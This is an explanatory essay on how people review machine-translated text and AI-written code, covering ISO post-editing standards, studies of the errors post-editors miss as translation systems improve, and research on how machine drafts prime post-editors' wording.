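# Reviewing high-quality machine translation and AI-generated code

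## What reviewers of machine translation and AI-generated code do

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation (MT) with the source text at hand. In code review, someone who did not write a proposed change to a program examines it before it becomes part of the program. People in both jobs increasingly check drafts that software wrote, whether translations from MT systems or code from AI coding assistants.

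Older statistical MT systems (SMT) assembled translations from stored phrases, and the joins often showed. Neural systems (NMT) and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, generate whole sentences that mostly read well. Reviewers can take clumsy wording as a sign that the meaning may be wrong too, but they get no such sign when a smooth sentence contains the wrong name. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but those that remain may therefore be easier to miss.

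### A sentence on its way to the client

In an invented example, a German report on a clinical trial contains the sentence "Das Medikament hat die Symptome nicht gelindert" ("The drug did not relieve the symptoms"). A translation company loads the report into its translation software, which splits the text into segments, usually one sentence each. A machine translation system drafts English for every segment, but translates this one as "The drug relieved the symptoms." The post-editor sees the German beside the English and either restores the "not" or leaves the sentence unchanged. On some jobs, a second person, the reviser, then compares the post-edited English with the German. Finally, a project manager confirms that the job meets the client's specifications, and the company delivers it.

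The draft has an accuracy error because its meaning differs from the source's. It is perfectly fluent, meaning that it is natural and grammatical to someone who never sees the source. Annotators who grade translations also record how severe each error is. A major error changes the meaning or seriously hinders the reader, while a minor error is a small flaw such as a stray comma. The missing "not" is a major error, but the sentence is fluent, so rereading the English alone will not expose it.

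In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) built a test set of corrupted translations, some of this kind, to find out whether automatic quality metrics detect them. They flipped negations and swapped names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became a painting by Pablo Picasso. They also showed native speakers the source with the clean and the corrupted version, and the speakers preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases. This is much easier than post-editing, because the speakers could see where the two versions differed, whereas a post-editor has only one version and no hint of where an error might be. The set also included errors that are easy to spot, such as typos and sentences in the wrong language.

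*LangMark* (2025), released by the translation company Welocalize and Duke University, contains 206,983 segments from the software firm Smartsheet's marketing documents. Each segment has its English source, a machine draft and a post-edited version in one of seven languages. The post-editors had more than five years' experience and worked with glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated. Their job was to correct the drafts, not rewrite them. One Spanish draft translated "our people" as "our nation" or "our community", and a German one translated "pitch", in the business sense, as "tar". I expect the Spanish error to be harder to catch, because a reader is less likely to question a company's pride in its nation than a mention of tar in a sales text, which would probably seem out of place.

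### What the ISO standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one standard for translation by people, ISO 17100, and another for post-editing, ISO 18587. In the first, ISO (2015) distinguishes three kinds of examination:

| Term in ISO 17100 | Who does it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The translator | Their own translation |
| Revision | A reviser | The translation against the source text |
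| Review | A specialist in the subject | The translation alone |

A reviewer in this narrow sense would accept the trial sentence unless something else in the report contradicted it. In ordinary usage, and for code, a reviewer is anyone who checks the work. Under ISO 17100, a reviser must have a translator's competences and qualifications, plus experience of translating or revising in the field. A qualified translator has either a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* explains that the standard also makes revision by a second person compulsory. The standard does not cover raw machine output that a person then post-edits.

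ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) defines full post-editing as work that yields a product comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing aims only for a "merely comprehensible text". The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and light post-editing is covered only in an informative annex. Before the work starts, the translation company must have a way of deciding whether the text is suitable for machine translation. After post-editing, the project manager carries out a final verification, confirming that the job meets its specifications. The standard's table of contents has no heading for revision by a second person.

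People in the trade disagree about whether post-editing needs such a revision. Balbo reports that some equate post-editing with revision, since a person is already checking a translation against its source. Others regard it as the first translation, which nobody has yet revised. For the German sentence, a second person would get a chance to notice the missing "not" only if the post-edited text were also revised.

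Both standards are under revision. ISO lists a second edition of ISO 17100 as an approved project with a working-group draft. The revision of ISO 18587 is further along. DIN (2026), the German standards body, is holding a public enquiry on a draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, so the 2017 edition is still current. The draft's title replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output". Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, had reported earlier that the drafting group wanted this wording to cover LLMs but had dropped it because ISO's rules did not allow a change of title. She also described a new clause on whether a text suits post-editing, and a greater role for the client's specifications in setting the level of the work.

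### A code change on its way into the program

Suppose an online shop wants orders of €100 or more to ship free. A developer gives that requirement to an AI assistant, which writes:

```
def shipping_cost(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The code is tidy and runs, but it wrongly charges €4.90 for shipping on an order of exactly €100. The comparison should be "greater than or equal to". Someone who reads the function without the requirement can't tell that this is a mistake, because a shop could choose to offer free shipping only above €100.

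The developer reads the draft and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description and a page for discussion. Automated checks then build the program and run its tests. If the tests use orders of €50 and €150, they pass. A second developer reads the changed lines, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves the change when satisfied. The team merges it into the main program only after this approval.

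This arrangement is lighter than earlier forms of review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal review to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM set out an inspection procedure with assigned roles, preparation, a meeting and follow-up. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Votta later found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone rather than in the meeting, and open-source projects such as Linux and Apache reviewed code through comments by email instead. GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, popularised the pull request. In studies the paper cites, 75% of GitHub projects required peer review of every contribution, and over 90% had set up automated builds and tests.

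The automated checks were supposed to free people to look for problems that machines could not judge, including changes that don't meet their requirements, such as the one with the €100 error.

### Where the two jobs meet and part

Post-editors of machine translation and reviewers of AI-generated code both receive a finished-looking draft they did not write and have to compare it with a second text, either the source text or the code's requirements. A draft can seem flawless when read alone and still be wrong, so judging it by how well it reads is a mistake in both jobs. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether findings about one job apply to the other, though they may not.

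The largest difference is that reviewers can run code but not a translation. Testing the function with an order of €100 settles the question about shipping, however carelessly people read the code. Someone still has to think of that test, and a test based on the same misreading will pass. The trial sentence can't be tested this way. Software can estimate whether a translation is good, but a person or program has to interpret the German to establish that "The drug relieved the symptoms" is wrong.

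Translators have a better reference to check against than code reviewers do, because the source text is complete and the software displays it segment by segment beside the draft. Requirements for code are often partial or known only to a colleague, so a reviewer may have to work out what the program should do before judging whether it does it. Kamalı and colleagues identify understanding the context of a change as the main difficulty for reviewers of pull requests, who often don't know why the change was made. A change can also break a part of the program that the pull request does not display.

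A post-editor corrects the text directly, while a code reviewer usually comments and leaves the correction to the author. Studies that count corrections in translation therefore measure a somewhat different act from studies that count comments in code review.

### How good the drafts are now

In 2017, ISO stated in the introduction to its post-editing standard that no MT system produced output equal to human translation. The yearly comparisons at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) no longer support that as a general rule. Annotators there grade human translations alongside machine ones, usually without giving the human version special status. Kim and colleagues reviewed these grades and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024.

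The organisers made the 2025 test harder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used software to select the news, speech and social media texts likely to be hardest for MT systems, and hired professional annotators to mark the errors. Human translations reached the winning cluster, the group of top-ranked entries, in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 of the 15.

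These rankings are relative, so a highly ranked translation can still contain many errors. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair, had at least one marked error. A system can therefore rank above the human translation and still leave a post-editor with a lot to correct.

According to *In the Blind* (2026), which reanalyses the released data from the 2026 evaluation, annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them major. The total combines strong and weak systems, so it does not show what the best system gets wrong. The most useful figure here would be the number of major errors that were accuracy errors in fluent sentences, but the data cannot show this because the annotators did not record error categories.

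In its call for specialised test sets, WMT warns that a fluent translation among seemingly perfect ones may be "seriously misleading", and that average scores can hide such a translation. Human translation from scratch is disappearing as the standard for comparison. WMT (2026) states that any reference translations in this year's data for automatic scoring are machine output that people post-edited or that software selected and reviewed.

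The available figures for code measure speed and the amount of review more than correctness. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, and other research in which AI-generated contributions went through more rounds of review than human ones. The extra rounds could equally be due to worse code or warier reviewers. Either way, faster drafting gives reviewers more code to check.

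### Two ways to count what a review misses

Whether better drafts make for worse reviewing depends on what one counts. The miss rate is a proportion:

**miss rate = errors left uncorrected ÷ errors present before the review**

Residual errors are a plain number, the errors still in the work when the review is over:

**residual errors = (miss rate × errors present before the review) + errors the reviewer introduced**

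If a poor draft has 40 errors and the post-editor corrects 30, 10 remain, a miss rate of 25%. If a better draft of the same text has 10 errors and the post-editor corrects 6, the miss rate rises to 40%, but the client gets a text with 4 errors instead of 10, assuming the post-editor added none in either case.

Residual errors rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the number of errors in the draft shrinks. In this example, the miss rate would have to more than quadruple from 25%, which is impossible. But a rise is quite possible for a careful reviewer who starts with a miss rate of 10% and receives a draft with half as many errors. Any miss rate above 20% would then leave more errors in the text than before.

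Neither measure accounts for severity. Four dropped negations are worse than ten misplaced commas, so a text with fewer residual errors can still be more dangerous. The miss rate also becomes unstable as drafts improve, since in a text with 10 errors, one extra miss changes it by ten percentage points. Calculating the miss rate also requires the total number of errors in the draft, which nobody knows in everyday work. Researchers have to search the draft independently for every error, or plant their own errors and count how many the reviewer corrects.

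## Whether post-editors miss more errors as machine translation improves

Many post-editing experiments do not count the errors in the draft, so they can't yield a miss rate. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, counted them in translations of the same text by Google's statistical system and its neural successor. Students missed a larger share of the major errors in the neural draft than in the statistical one, but left fewer major errors in the final text. It is much less certain that professionals do the same.

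### Students correcting Google's old and new systems

The students had to turn a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs from the English Wikipedia into publishable Japanese. In 2014, Yamada gave 43 students at two universities a draft from Google's statistical system. For the new experiment, 28 students at another university received the draft that Google Translate produced in June 2017. None of them was majoring in translation, but all were taking a practical translation course that included two or three sessions on post-editing. They did the work at home, as part of an assignment due in a week, in a file that showed the source and draft side by side.

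| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Errors in the draft, major and minor | 43 | 27 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected (average) | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left (average) | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Miss rate | 22.3% | 32% |

The students' miss rate was 1.4 times as high with the neural system, but its draft contained a third as many major errors, so they handed in a better text.

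The evidence for a rise in the miss rate is weaker than the percentages suggest. Yamada describes the correction rate as poorer in the abstract but states in the conclusion that the difference was not statistically significant. The neural draft had only ten major errors, and if the students had caught one more on average, their correction rate would have been 78%, the same as in 2014. Individual rates in both groups ranged from about 40% to 90% or slightly more, so they depended far more on the student than on the system. The two groups were also separate cohorts, and everyone worked on the same text, so differences between the cohorts or the choice of text could have affected the result.

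About half of the errors that students left in the neural version were in two of the 26 segments. In one, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT, but the draft said he moved there. The Japanese sounded natural, and students edited this segment less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the error. In the other, Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer, which the draft rendered as "became a member". Students edited this segment more than average, but often wrongly. Some wrote that he had invested money, which was true but not in the source. Yamada attributes both failures to the students' English. A professional might have caught both errors easily.

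Yamada cites a correction rate of 85% as a professional standard, taken from *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing* (Comparin and Mendes, 2017). The figure is a poor comparison for Yamada's own rate, which covers only major errors that were already in the machine translation. Comparin and Mendes studied English texts that Google's system had translated into Italian for Unbabel, a company whose online community of editors corrects machine translations. A single annotator per text marked errors before and after the first round of editing, and the total fell from 1,104 to 170, a net reduction in errors of every severity. The second count includes any errors the editors introduced. It also includes some that the annotator could mark only once a worse error in the same place had gone, because the software allowed one error per expression.

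Even a careful list of errors is likely to be incomplete. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators rechecked their own error annotations of translated news. They deleted about 10% of the errors they had marked, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. An annotator and a post-editor are likely to overlook some of the same errors, so a miss rate based on one round of annotation is probably too low. If Yamada and all the students had overlooked the same two major errors in the neural draft, the true miss rate would be 5.2 out of 12, or 43%. The statistical draft probably contained fewer overlooked errors because its faults were easier to see, in which case the real gap between the two systems would be wider than Yamada reported.

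### Professionals with better and worse drafts

In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) deliberately lowered the quality of machine translation by training nine English-to-Spanish statistical systems on progressively less text. The first system was trained on 14.7 million sentences, and each of the others on half as much text as the one before, down to 57,000 sentences. Nine professional translators each post-edited every sentence of four news texts once, working on roughly equal amounts of output from all nine systems.

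In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's study, about one in four post-edited sentences from the worst machine translation system failed, compared with about one in nine from the best. A sentence failed if it scored below 95% after deductions for errors. Post-edited translations had 4.8 major errors per thousand words with the worst system and 1.7 with the best. But the system that ranked sixth before editing ended up with the fewest, at 1.0. The share of failed sentences differed significantly only between that system and the worst. Very poor drafts thus seem to lead to worse finished translations, while smaller differences between drafts may not matter. The study did not count the errors in the drafts, so nobody can work out what share the translators missed.

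Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, ran a similar experiment with neural systems translating English into Czech. Thirteen systems translated eight documents, including news stories, a lease and an audit report, and 15 professional post-editors corrected the drafts. The post-editors also received some human translations, which were not labelled as such, and some documents with no draft. Then 17 professional revisers corrected the results and graded every error they found from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical).

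The quality of the MT system had no measurable effect on the severity of the errors the revisers found. Zouhar and colleagues measured system quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Severity depended more on the type of text, averaging 0.26 per sentence in the lease and 0.74 in the news, against 0.51 overall.

This is at best weak evidence that post-editors miss a larger share of errors in better drafts. If a better draft starts with fewer errors but the finished text has just as many, the post-editor must have missed a larger share or introduced more. But most of the 13 systems were of similar quality, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The revisers also found fault with human translations that had not been post-edited (0.59), and some of these marks may reflect taste, which better MT would not remove. Any fluent mistranslation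 that both the post-editor and the reviser missed is also absent from the data.

In one condition, revisers received the raw output of a strong system mixed in with post-edited texts. Their instructions said that a text might be unedited MT and asked them to correct only true errors. They graded the raw output's errors at 0.83 per sentence, compared with 0.28 when a post-editor had corrected the same system's output first.

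The revisers nonetheless changed the raw output very little. Their version scored 0.92 for similarity to the raw output, where 1 means identical, while the post-editors' version of the same system's output scored 0.80. Revisers made larger changes to some texts that a post-editor had already corrected. They spent about four seconds per word on the raw output, half as long as the post-editors had. Zouhar and colleagues included this condition because post-editors probably expect more to correct than revisers do. If so, the revisers may have missed errors that they would have corrected as post-editors. Or they may simply have followed the instruction to leave matters of preference alone. Nobody checked the text after the revisers finished, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

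Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared three commercial neural systems on abstracts of English papers about natural language processing, the field that includes machine translation. Sixteen researchers from the field post-edited the French drafts, often of their own papers, as did four people with a background in translation or linguistics. DeepL produced the best drafts, but the best finished texts came from Systran's, which scored 89.7 out of 100 after post-editing, against 84.5 for DeepL's. eTranslation, the weakest system, led to the weakest results in the translation and linguistics group, but the field experts' results were not worse with its drafts.

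For 24 of the abstracts, Minder and colleagues also recorded what happened to each error, which makes it possible to calculate a miss rate for each group:

| | Field experts | Translation group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Miss rate | 28% | 46% |
| Errors introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Residual errors | 131 | 190 |

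The gap of 18 percentage points between the groups is almost twice the gap Yamada found between the two Google systems. Knowing the subject evidently helps, as does having written the paper. But the counts combine the three systems, so they can't show whether either group missed more errors in DeepL's drafts than in eTranslation's. The translation group also had only four people, so one careless or hurried person could have shifted its figures considerably.

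Other experiments with professionals were not designed to measure missed errors. In *What Do Post-Editors Correct?* (Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia, 2021), two professionals post-edited a statistical machine translation of a medical text and two others post-edited a neural one. Those with the neural draft corrected fewer errors. But the study treated every edit as the correction of an error, so it did not count errors that both post-editors overlooked. Fewer corrections could mean that the draft was better or that more errors got through. *QE4PE* (2025) had 42 professionals work on the output of a single neural system and varied the highlighting of possible errors, not the quality of the translation.

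### Translators working with large language models

There is even less evidence about LLMs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 translators recruited through the freelancing sites Fiverr and Freelancer. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced professionals graded each translation on a seven-point scale. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, grades rose by a quarter of a point and the work took about 12% less time.

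Translators with stronger models therefore produced better work in less time. If they also became less careful, this did not cancel out the gain. They had an unusually good reason to be careful, since Merali paid a $2 bonus for every text graded 6 or higher, on top of a flat $10 for the whole experiment.

The graders never saw the models' raw output, so their grades don't show what share of the errors the translators missed. The grades would go up even if translators missed twice the share of a stronger model's errors, as long as that model made only a third as many. The models are also old (the largest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024), so the results provide little evidence about drafts in which serious errors are rare.

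None of these experiments measured the share of errors that professionals miss in better and worse drafts of the same text. The claim that they miss more as MT improves is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is a difference among Yamada's students that may be due to chance.

### Harder errors or less watchful post-editors

If the miss rate does rise, one explanation is that better systems remove the errors that are easy to spot. The remaining errors are harder to find, so post-editors who are as careful as before catch a smaller share. The other explanation is that post-editors become less watchful. After confirming 30 good segments in a row, they may read the next one less closely and miss errors they would have caught in a worse draft.

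In an invented example, a post-editor catches 90% of easy errors, such as garbled word order, and 60% of hard ones, such as fluent mistranslations. She is equally watchful with both drafts:

| | Weaker draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors present | 20 | 2 |
| Hard errors present | 10 | 8 |
| Easy errors caught (90%) | 18 | 1.8 |
| Hard errors caught (60%) | 6 | 4.8 |
| Total caught | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6.6 of 10 (66%) |
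| Errors left | 6 | 3.4 |

The fractions are averages over many such texts. Her correction rate falls by 14 percentage points, more than it did among Yamada's students, even though she is as careful as before. A manager who saw only the totals might well think she had become complacent.

The two explanations also have different consequences for the client. If the remaining errors are just harder on average, a system that removes some errors and adds none can't make the finished text worse, because each remaining error is as likely to be caught as before. Lower watchfulness could make it worse, but only if it fell a lot. In the example, if the post-editor caught only 60% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones in the better draft, she would leave 6.4 errors, compared with 6 in the weaker draft. A new system may also make errors that the old one didn't. If enough of those are hard to spot,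 the text can get worse even if the post-editor stays just as watchful.

There is some evidence that the errors that remain as machine translation improves are harder to correct. Comparin and Mendes found that editing reduced fluency errors by 90% but accuracy errors by only 77%. If better systems mainly remove fluency errors, the overall correction rate should fall for that reason alone. In the experiment by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, nearly all the major errors that professionals left were accuracy errors, mostly mistranslations.

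Yamada's results suggest the same. The same two segments gave students the most trouble in both the neural and the statistical drafts, so these errors were hard regardless of the surrounding text. Yamada also compared the errors in both drafts with those in the students' own translations. The statistical system often left words untranslated or got the syntax wrong, which people notice easily. The neural system's errors were more like the students' own, and Yamada argues that this made them harder for the students to spot. Still, the neural system also removed some hard errors, in two segments that many students had failed to correct in 2014.

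Differences in the kind of error could also explain the odd result in Minder and colleagues' comparison. About a quarter of the errors in DeepL's drafts distorted or omitted content. Only about a tenth of the errors in Systran's drafts did so, and most of the others were in language or terminology. Systran's drafts may have needed more correction, but their errors may have been easier for post-editors to notice. The comparison covered only 24 abstracts and the researchers did not test this explanation, so it is no more than a guess.

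Mutal, Volkart and colleagues (2019), in *Differences between SMT and NMT Output*, also concluded that errors are easier to identify in statistical output. They trained a statistical and a neural system on the same German and French texts from Swiss Post, then marked places where the output differed from an existing human translation. Three Swiss Post translators decided whether they would change each marked passage. At least two of the three would have changed 69% of the passages in the statistical output, but only 15% in the neural output. The translators also agreed less about the neural passages. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored 0.33 for the statistical system and 0.17 for the neural one, and the second figure was not statistically significant.

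This is weaker support than it may seem. Most of the marked neural passages were acceptable paraphrases, so the translators may have been disagreeing about style rather than about whether they saw an error. The measure of agreement also tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, as they were here. The researchers had also marked the passages in red, so the translators did not have to find them.

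There is little evidence that post-editors become less watchful as machine translation improves. Yamada asked the students how much effort post-editing had taken compared with translating from scratch. The average was 75% for the statistical draft and 79% for the neural one, but the difference was not significant. Students who had relaxed over the better draft might have reported less effort, but people are not very good at judging this afterwards. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the revisers who barely changed raw MT output may have been less watchful because they expected a finished text. That would be an effect of the job they thought they were doing rather than of the draft's quality.

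Harder errors are the better-supported explanation and would alone account for everything Yamada observed. But none of these experiments could have detected a moderate loss of watchfulness, because the researchers always changed the errors and the surrounding text together.

### Planting the same errors in better and worse text

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the errors the same and change only the text around them. They could take the German trial report from the earlier example and plant ten mistranslated sentences in its English translation. One could be "The drug relieved the symptoms", as the translation of a German sentence that means the drug did not relieve them. The ten sentences would be identical in two versions of the translation, but a strong MT system would translate the rest of one version and a weak system the rest of the other. Any influence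 of the planted sentences' own wording on the post-editor (priming) would then be the same in both versions.

Each post-editor would correct two different reports containing planted errors, one with good surrounding text and one with poor. The researchers would vary which report had the good text and which version came first between participants, so that neither a difficult report nor tiredness at the end of the day could bias the comparison. Participants would correct every error they found, but the researchers would count only the planted ones.

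If post-editors caught the planted errors equally often in both versions, better surrounding text would not have made them less watchful, and the miss rate in ordinary work would probably be rising because the remaining errors are harder to spot. If they caught fewer in the better version, reduced watchfulness would be part of the reason. They might instead catch fewer in the worse version because repairing so many other sentences had tired them, in which case better MT would help people find the errors that remain.

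The reports in this test would have to be long, because ten planted errors would turn a short, good translation into a bad one. In the poor version, a fluent planted error might look reliable among clumsy sentences and escape scrutiny, which would hide a loss of watchfulness in the better version. Planting a few clumsy errors as well would help to detect this. The researchers should also record the time spent on each segment, since a post-editor with a poor draft and a fixed deadline has less time for the planted errors.

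Such an experiment would need more people than most of those described above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 70% to 60%, researchers would need roughly 350 opportunities to catch an error in each version. With ten planted errors per report, they would need about 36 post-editors, and probably more, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. Zouhar and colleagues had only 15, but Merali recruited 300 translators online, so a sample of this size is feasible.

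## How a machine draft influences the post-editor's wording and judgement

Someone who has just read one translation of a sentence finds it harder to think of another. Researchers call this priming. It can lead post-editors to keep correct wording that they would not have chosen themselves, which leaves traces of the machine's style in an accurate text. It can also lead them to accept a wrong translation because it is already there and seems reasonable.

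Suppose the machine correctly translates the German sentence from the trial report as "The drug did not alleviate the symptoms". A post-editor who would have written "relieve" leaves "alleviate", and the client loses nothing. If the machine instead writes "The drug relieved the symptoms" and the post-editor accepts it, the client gets the opposite of what the German means. Style is much easier to study than accepted errors, because a program can measure vocabulary, but someone has to compare the translation with its source to find the errors.

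Priming does not necessarily make translations worse. For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 freelance professionals for each of three languages (Arabic, French and German) to translate 27 sentences from the English Wikipedia. The translators worked on some sentences unaided and on others with a Google Translate suggestion already in the text box, which they could edit or delete. Green and colleagues concluded that the suggestions primed the translators, but that they still produced new translations rather than copies. Post-editing was also faster, and online raters ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three languages. But the raters only chose the better of two translations at a time, so their rankings don't show how many wrong suggestions the translators accepted.

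One of the French drafts translated "loss of train of thought" using the French word "train", which does not work in this idiom. The post-editor replaced it with "fil" (thread) and made the subject plural, but kept the rest of the phrase. The wording that was kept could be a trace of the machine's style, or it could be what the post-editor would have written without a draft. To detect priming, researchers therefore need many sentences and something to compare them with.

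### Wrong translations that a post-editor left in place

Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, looked for accepted errors in item descriptions from eBay, their employer. Microsoft's statistical system translated 713 segments, about 15,000 words, from English into Portuguese. One post-editor corrected the output, and a second linguist then revised it to create a reference translation. Picinini and Ueffing checked whether each error the second linguist corrected came from the machine. They found 270 accepted errors, or 18 per thousand words. By their rule of thumb, a high-quality translation has no more than two errors of any kind per thousand words.

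These were the commonest types:

| Cause of the error | Accepted errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiable cause | 56 | "Neck pain" became "throat pain" |
| A word with several meanings | 54 | "The bar", meaning lawyers, became a place to drink |
| A modifier that could apply to several words | 22 | "Veteran" applied to the musicians but not to the DJs and public speakers |
| Omission | 16 | "Card" was missing from "card printers" |
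| Untranslated word | 15 | "Adaptogen" stayed in English |

Some of these errors would be easy to overlook, such as "throat pain" in a list that also mentions eye fatigue. Others are absurd even to someone who never sees the English. For example, "performance-conscious photographer" was translated as something like "a photographer who had not passed out", and fluency can't explain why the post-editor left it in.

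Inattention might explain why post-editors leave errors in the text, although Picinini and Ueffing tried to rule it out. They wanted to count only errors that the post-editor had read and decided to accept, so they looked for stretches of text with hardly any changes. They found one where the editing was clearly incomplete and excluded it. This method detects a long run of skipped segments but would probably miss a single segment that the post-editor skimmed.

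The term "bias errors" also implies that the draft caused them, but the study can't show this because nobody translated the same descriptions from scratch. A post-editor who doesn't know that "bar" can refer to lawyers would mistranslate it without a draft too. The results come from one person's work and depend on one linguist's idea of a perfect translation. Picinini and Ueffing did not count the errors that the post-editor corrected, so the miss rate can't be calculated.

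Newer systems would presumably have given this post-editor fewer errors to accept. When Picinini and Ueffing ran the 22 segments with modifier errors through Microsoft's neural system, it got 10 of them right. They did not have the new output post-edited, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors would have been easier to spot.

### From "Zinsen" to "Interesse" to "Relevanz"

At the European Commission's translation service, revisers check post-edited texts, so researchers can compare the machine draft, the post-edited text and the revised text of each sentence. Vardaro, Hansen-Schirra and Schaeffer (2019) did this for the service's German department in *Comparing the Quality of Neural Machine Translation and Professional Post-Editing*. Most of the necessary corrections concerned word choice. If a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the reviser was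 likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Vardaro and colleagues call this "a certain transitivity" between the machine and the post-editor, meaning that a problem in the draft seems to persist even after the post-editor has worked on it.

The same three researchers give an example in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019), which also reports an eye-tracking experiment. The source text in the example is the heading "Interest, scope, functions and purpose of Binding Valuation Information", which refers to official decisions on the customs value of goods.

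| Version | "Interest" | "Valuation Information" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | Zinsen (interest on money) | Bewertungsinformationen (assessment information) |
| Post-edited | Interesse (interest in something) | Wertermittlungsauskünfte (information on determining value) |
| Revised | Relevanz (relevance) | Zollwertauskünfte (customs value information) |

The post-editor noticed that the heading had nothing to do with interest on money and replaced "Zinsen" with "Interesse", but the reviser still wasn't satisfied. If priming was responsible, "Zinsen" may have led the post-editor to look for another sense of "interest", and "Interesse" was the obvious candidate. Someone without a draft might have thought about the heading's purpose and arrived at "Relevanz" directly.

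However, "Interesse" did not come from the machine draft. It resembles the English "interest", so a translator working from scratch could easily have chosen it. The heading is also hard to translate because it is a list of nouns, with no verb to show which sense of "interest" the writer meant. "Valuation Information" is a specialist term that a post-editor could get wrong whatever the draft said, or without a draft.

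Difficulty could also explain the pattern in the whole corpus. In an invented example, 40 of 200 sentences are full of customs terms and the other 160 are easy. The post-editor corrects terminology in 32 of the hard sentences and 40 of the easy ones. The reviser then corrects terminology in one in four hard sentences and one in 40 easy ones, regardless of what the post-editor did. The reviser therefore corrects 9 of the 72 sentences that the post-editor also corrected (12.5%), but only 5 of the other 128 (about 4%). The two people's corrections would tend to fall in the same sentences even if the draft had influenced neither of them.

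The difficulty of the source text also fits Yamada's finding that students had the most trouble with the same two segments in both the statistical and the neural draft. To show priming, researchers have to keep the source sentences the same and change the draft. If the finished translations change with the draft, source difficulty can't be the reason. Research on style includes some comparisons of this kind.

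### How researchers measure post-editese

Translated texts tend to have simpler vocabulary than texts originally written in the language, and sentences that resemble the source. Researchers call such features translationese. Similarly, post-editese means the features that distinguish post-edited text from human translation done without a draft. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) used four measures to look for these features in three collections of news and subtitles covering five language pairs.

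Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The drug relieved the symptoms" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8. Lexical density is the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The same sentence has three, so it scores 0.6. The length gap is the difference in characters between source and translation, divided by the length of the source. Toral expected it to be smaller in post-edited text, assuming that people translating from scratch feel freer to write something longer or shorter.

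The measure of word-class sequences takes more steps. A program labels every word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Two statistical models, one built from labelled news in the source language and the other from news in the target language, then estimate how unexpected the sequence of labels is. This quantity is called perplexity, and the score is the difference between the two results:

**word-class score = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model**

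A high score means the translation is arranged like ordinary text in its own language. A French translation that kept putting adjectives before nouns, as English does, would score lower.

Toral compared post-edited and raw machine translations with human ones. The ranges cover six comparisons, because English to German occurs in two collections:

| Measure | Post-edited text | Raw machine output |
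|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | 1.2–4.8% lower | 2.9–10.9% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5–4.3% lower | 0.7–5.1% lower |
| Length gap | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1–38.5% lower |
| Word-class score | 2.0–13.8% lower | 3.1–33.7% lower |

Post-edited text always fell between raw machine output and human translation in vocabulary variety, and it did so in all but one comparison of word-class sequences. Toral concludes that post-editors improve the draft in these respects but can't fully escape its influence.

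That conclusion depends on texts that were not always comparable. Professionals post-edited the subtitles, but the human translators were volunteers who may not have been professionals. In one of the news collections, the source texts were themselves translations from Czech, and the human translators had worked from the Czech. These two collections, which account for five of the six comparisons, also used light post-editing, in which post-editors make as few changes as possible. They will therefore leave much of the machine's wording in place whether or not it influences their judgement.

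Only the Chinese-to-English news had full post-editing, professional translators throughout and sources originally written in Chinese. Post-edited text scored lower on all four measures there too, including 4.8% lower on vocabulary variety. The word-class result for this pair is less reliable than the others because the software that labels word classes makes more mistakes in Chinese.

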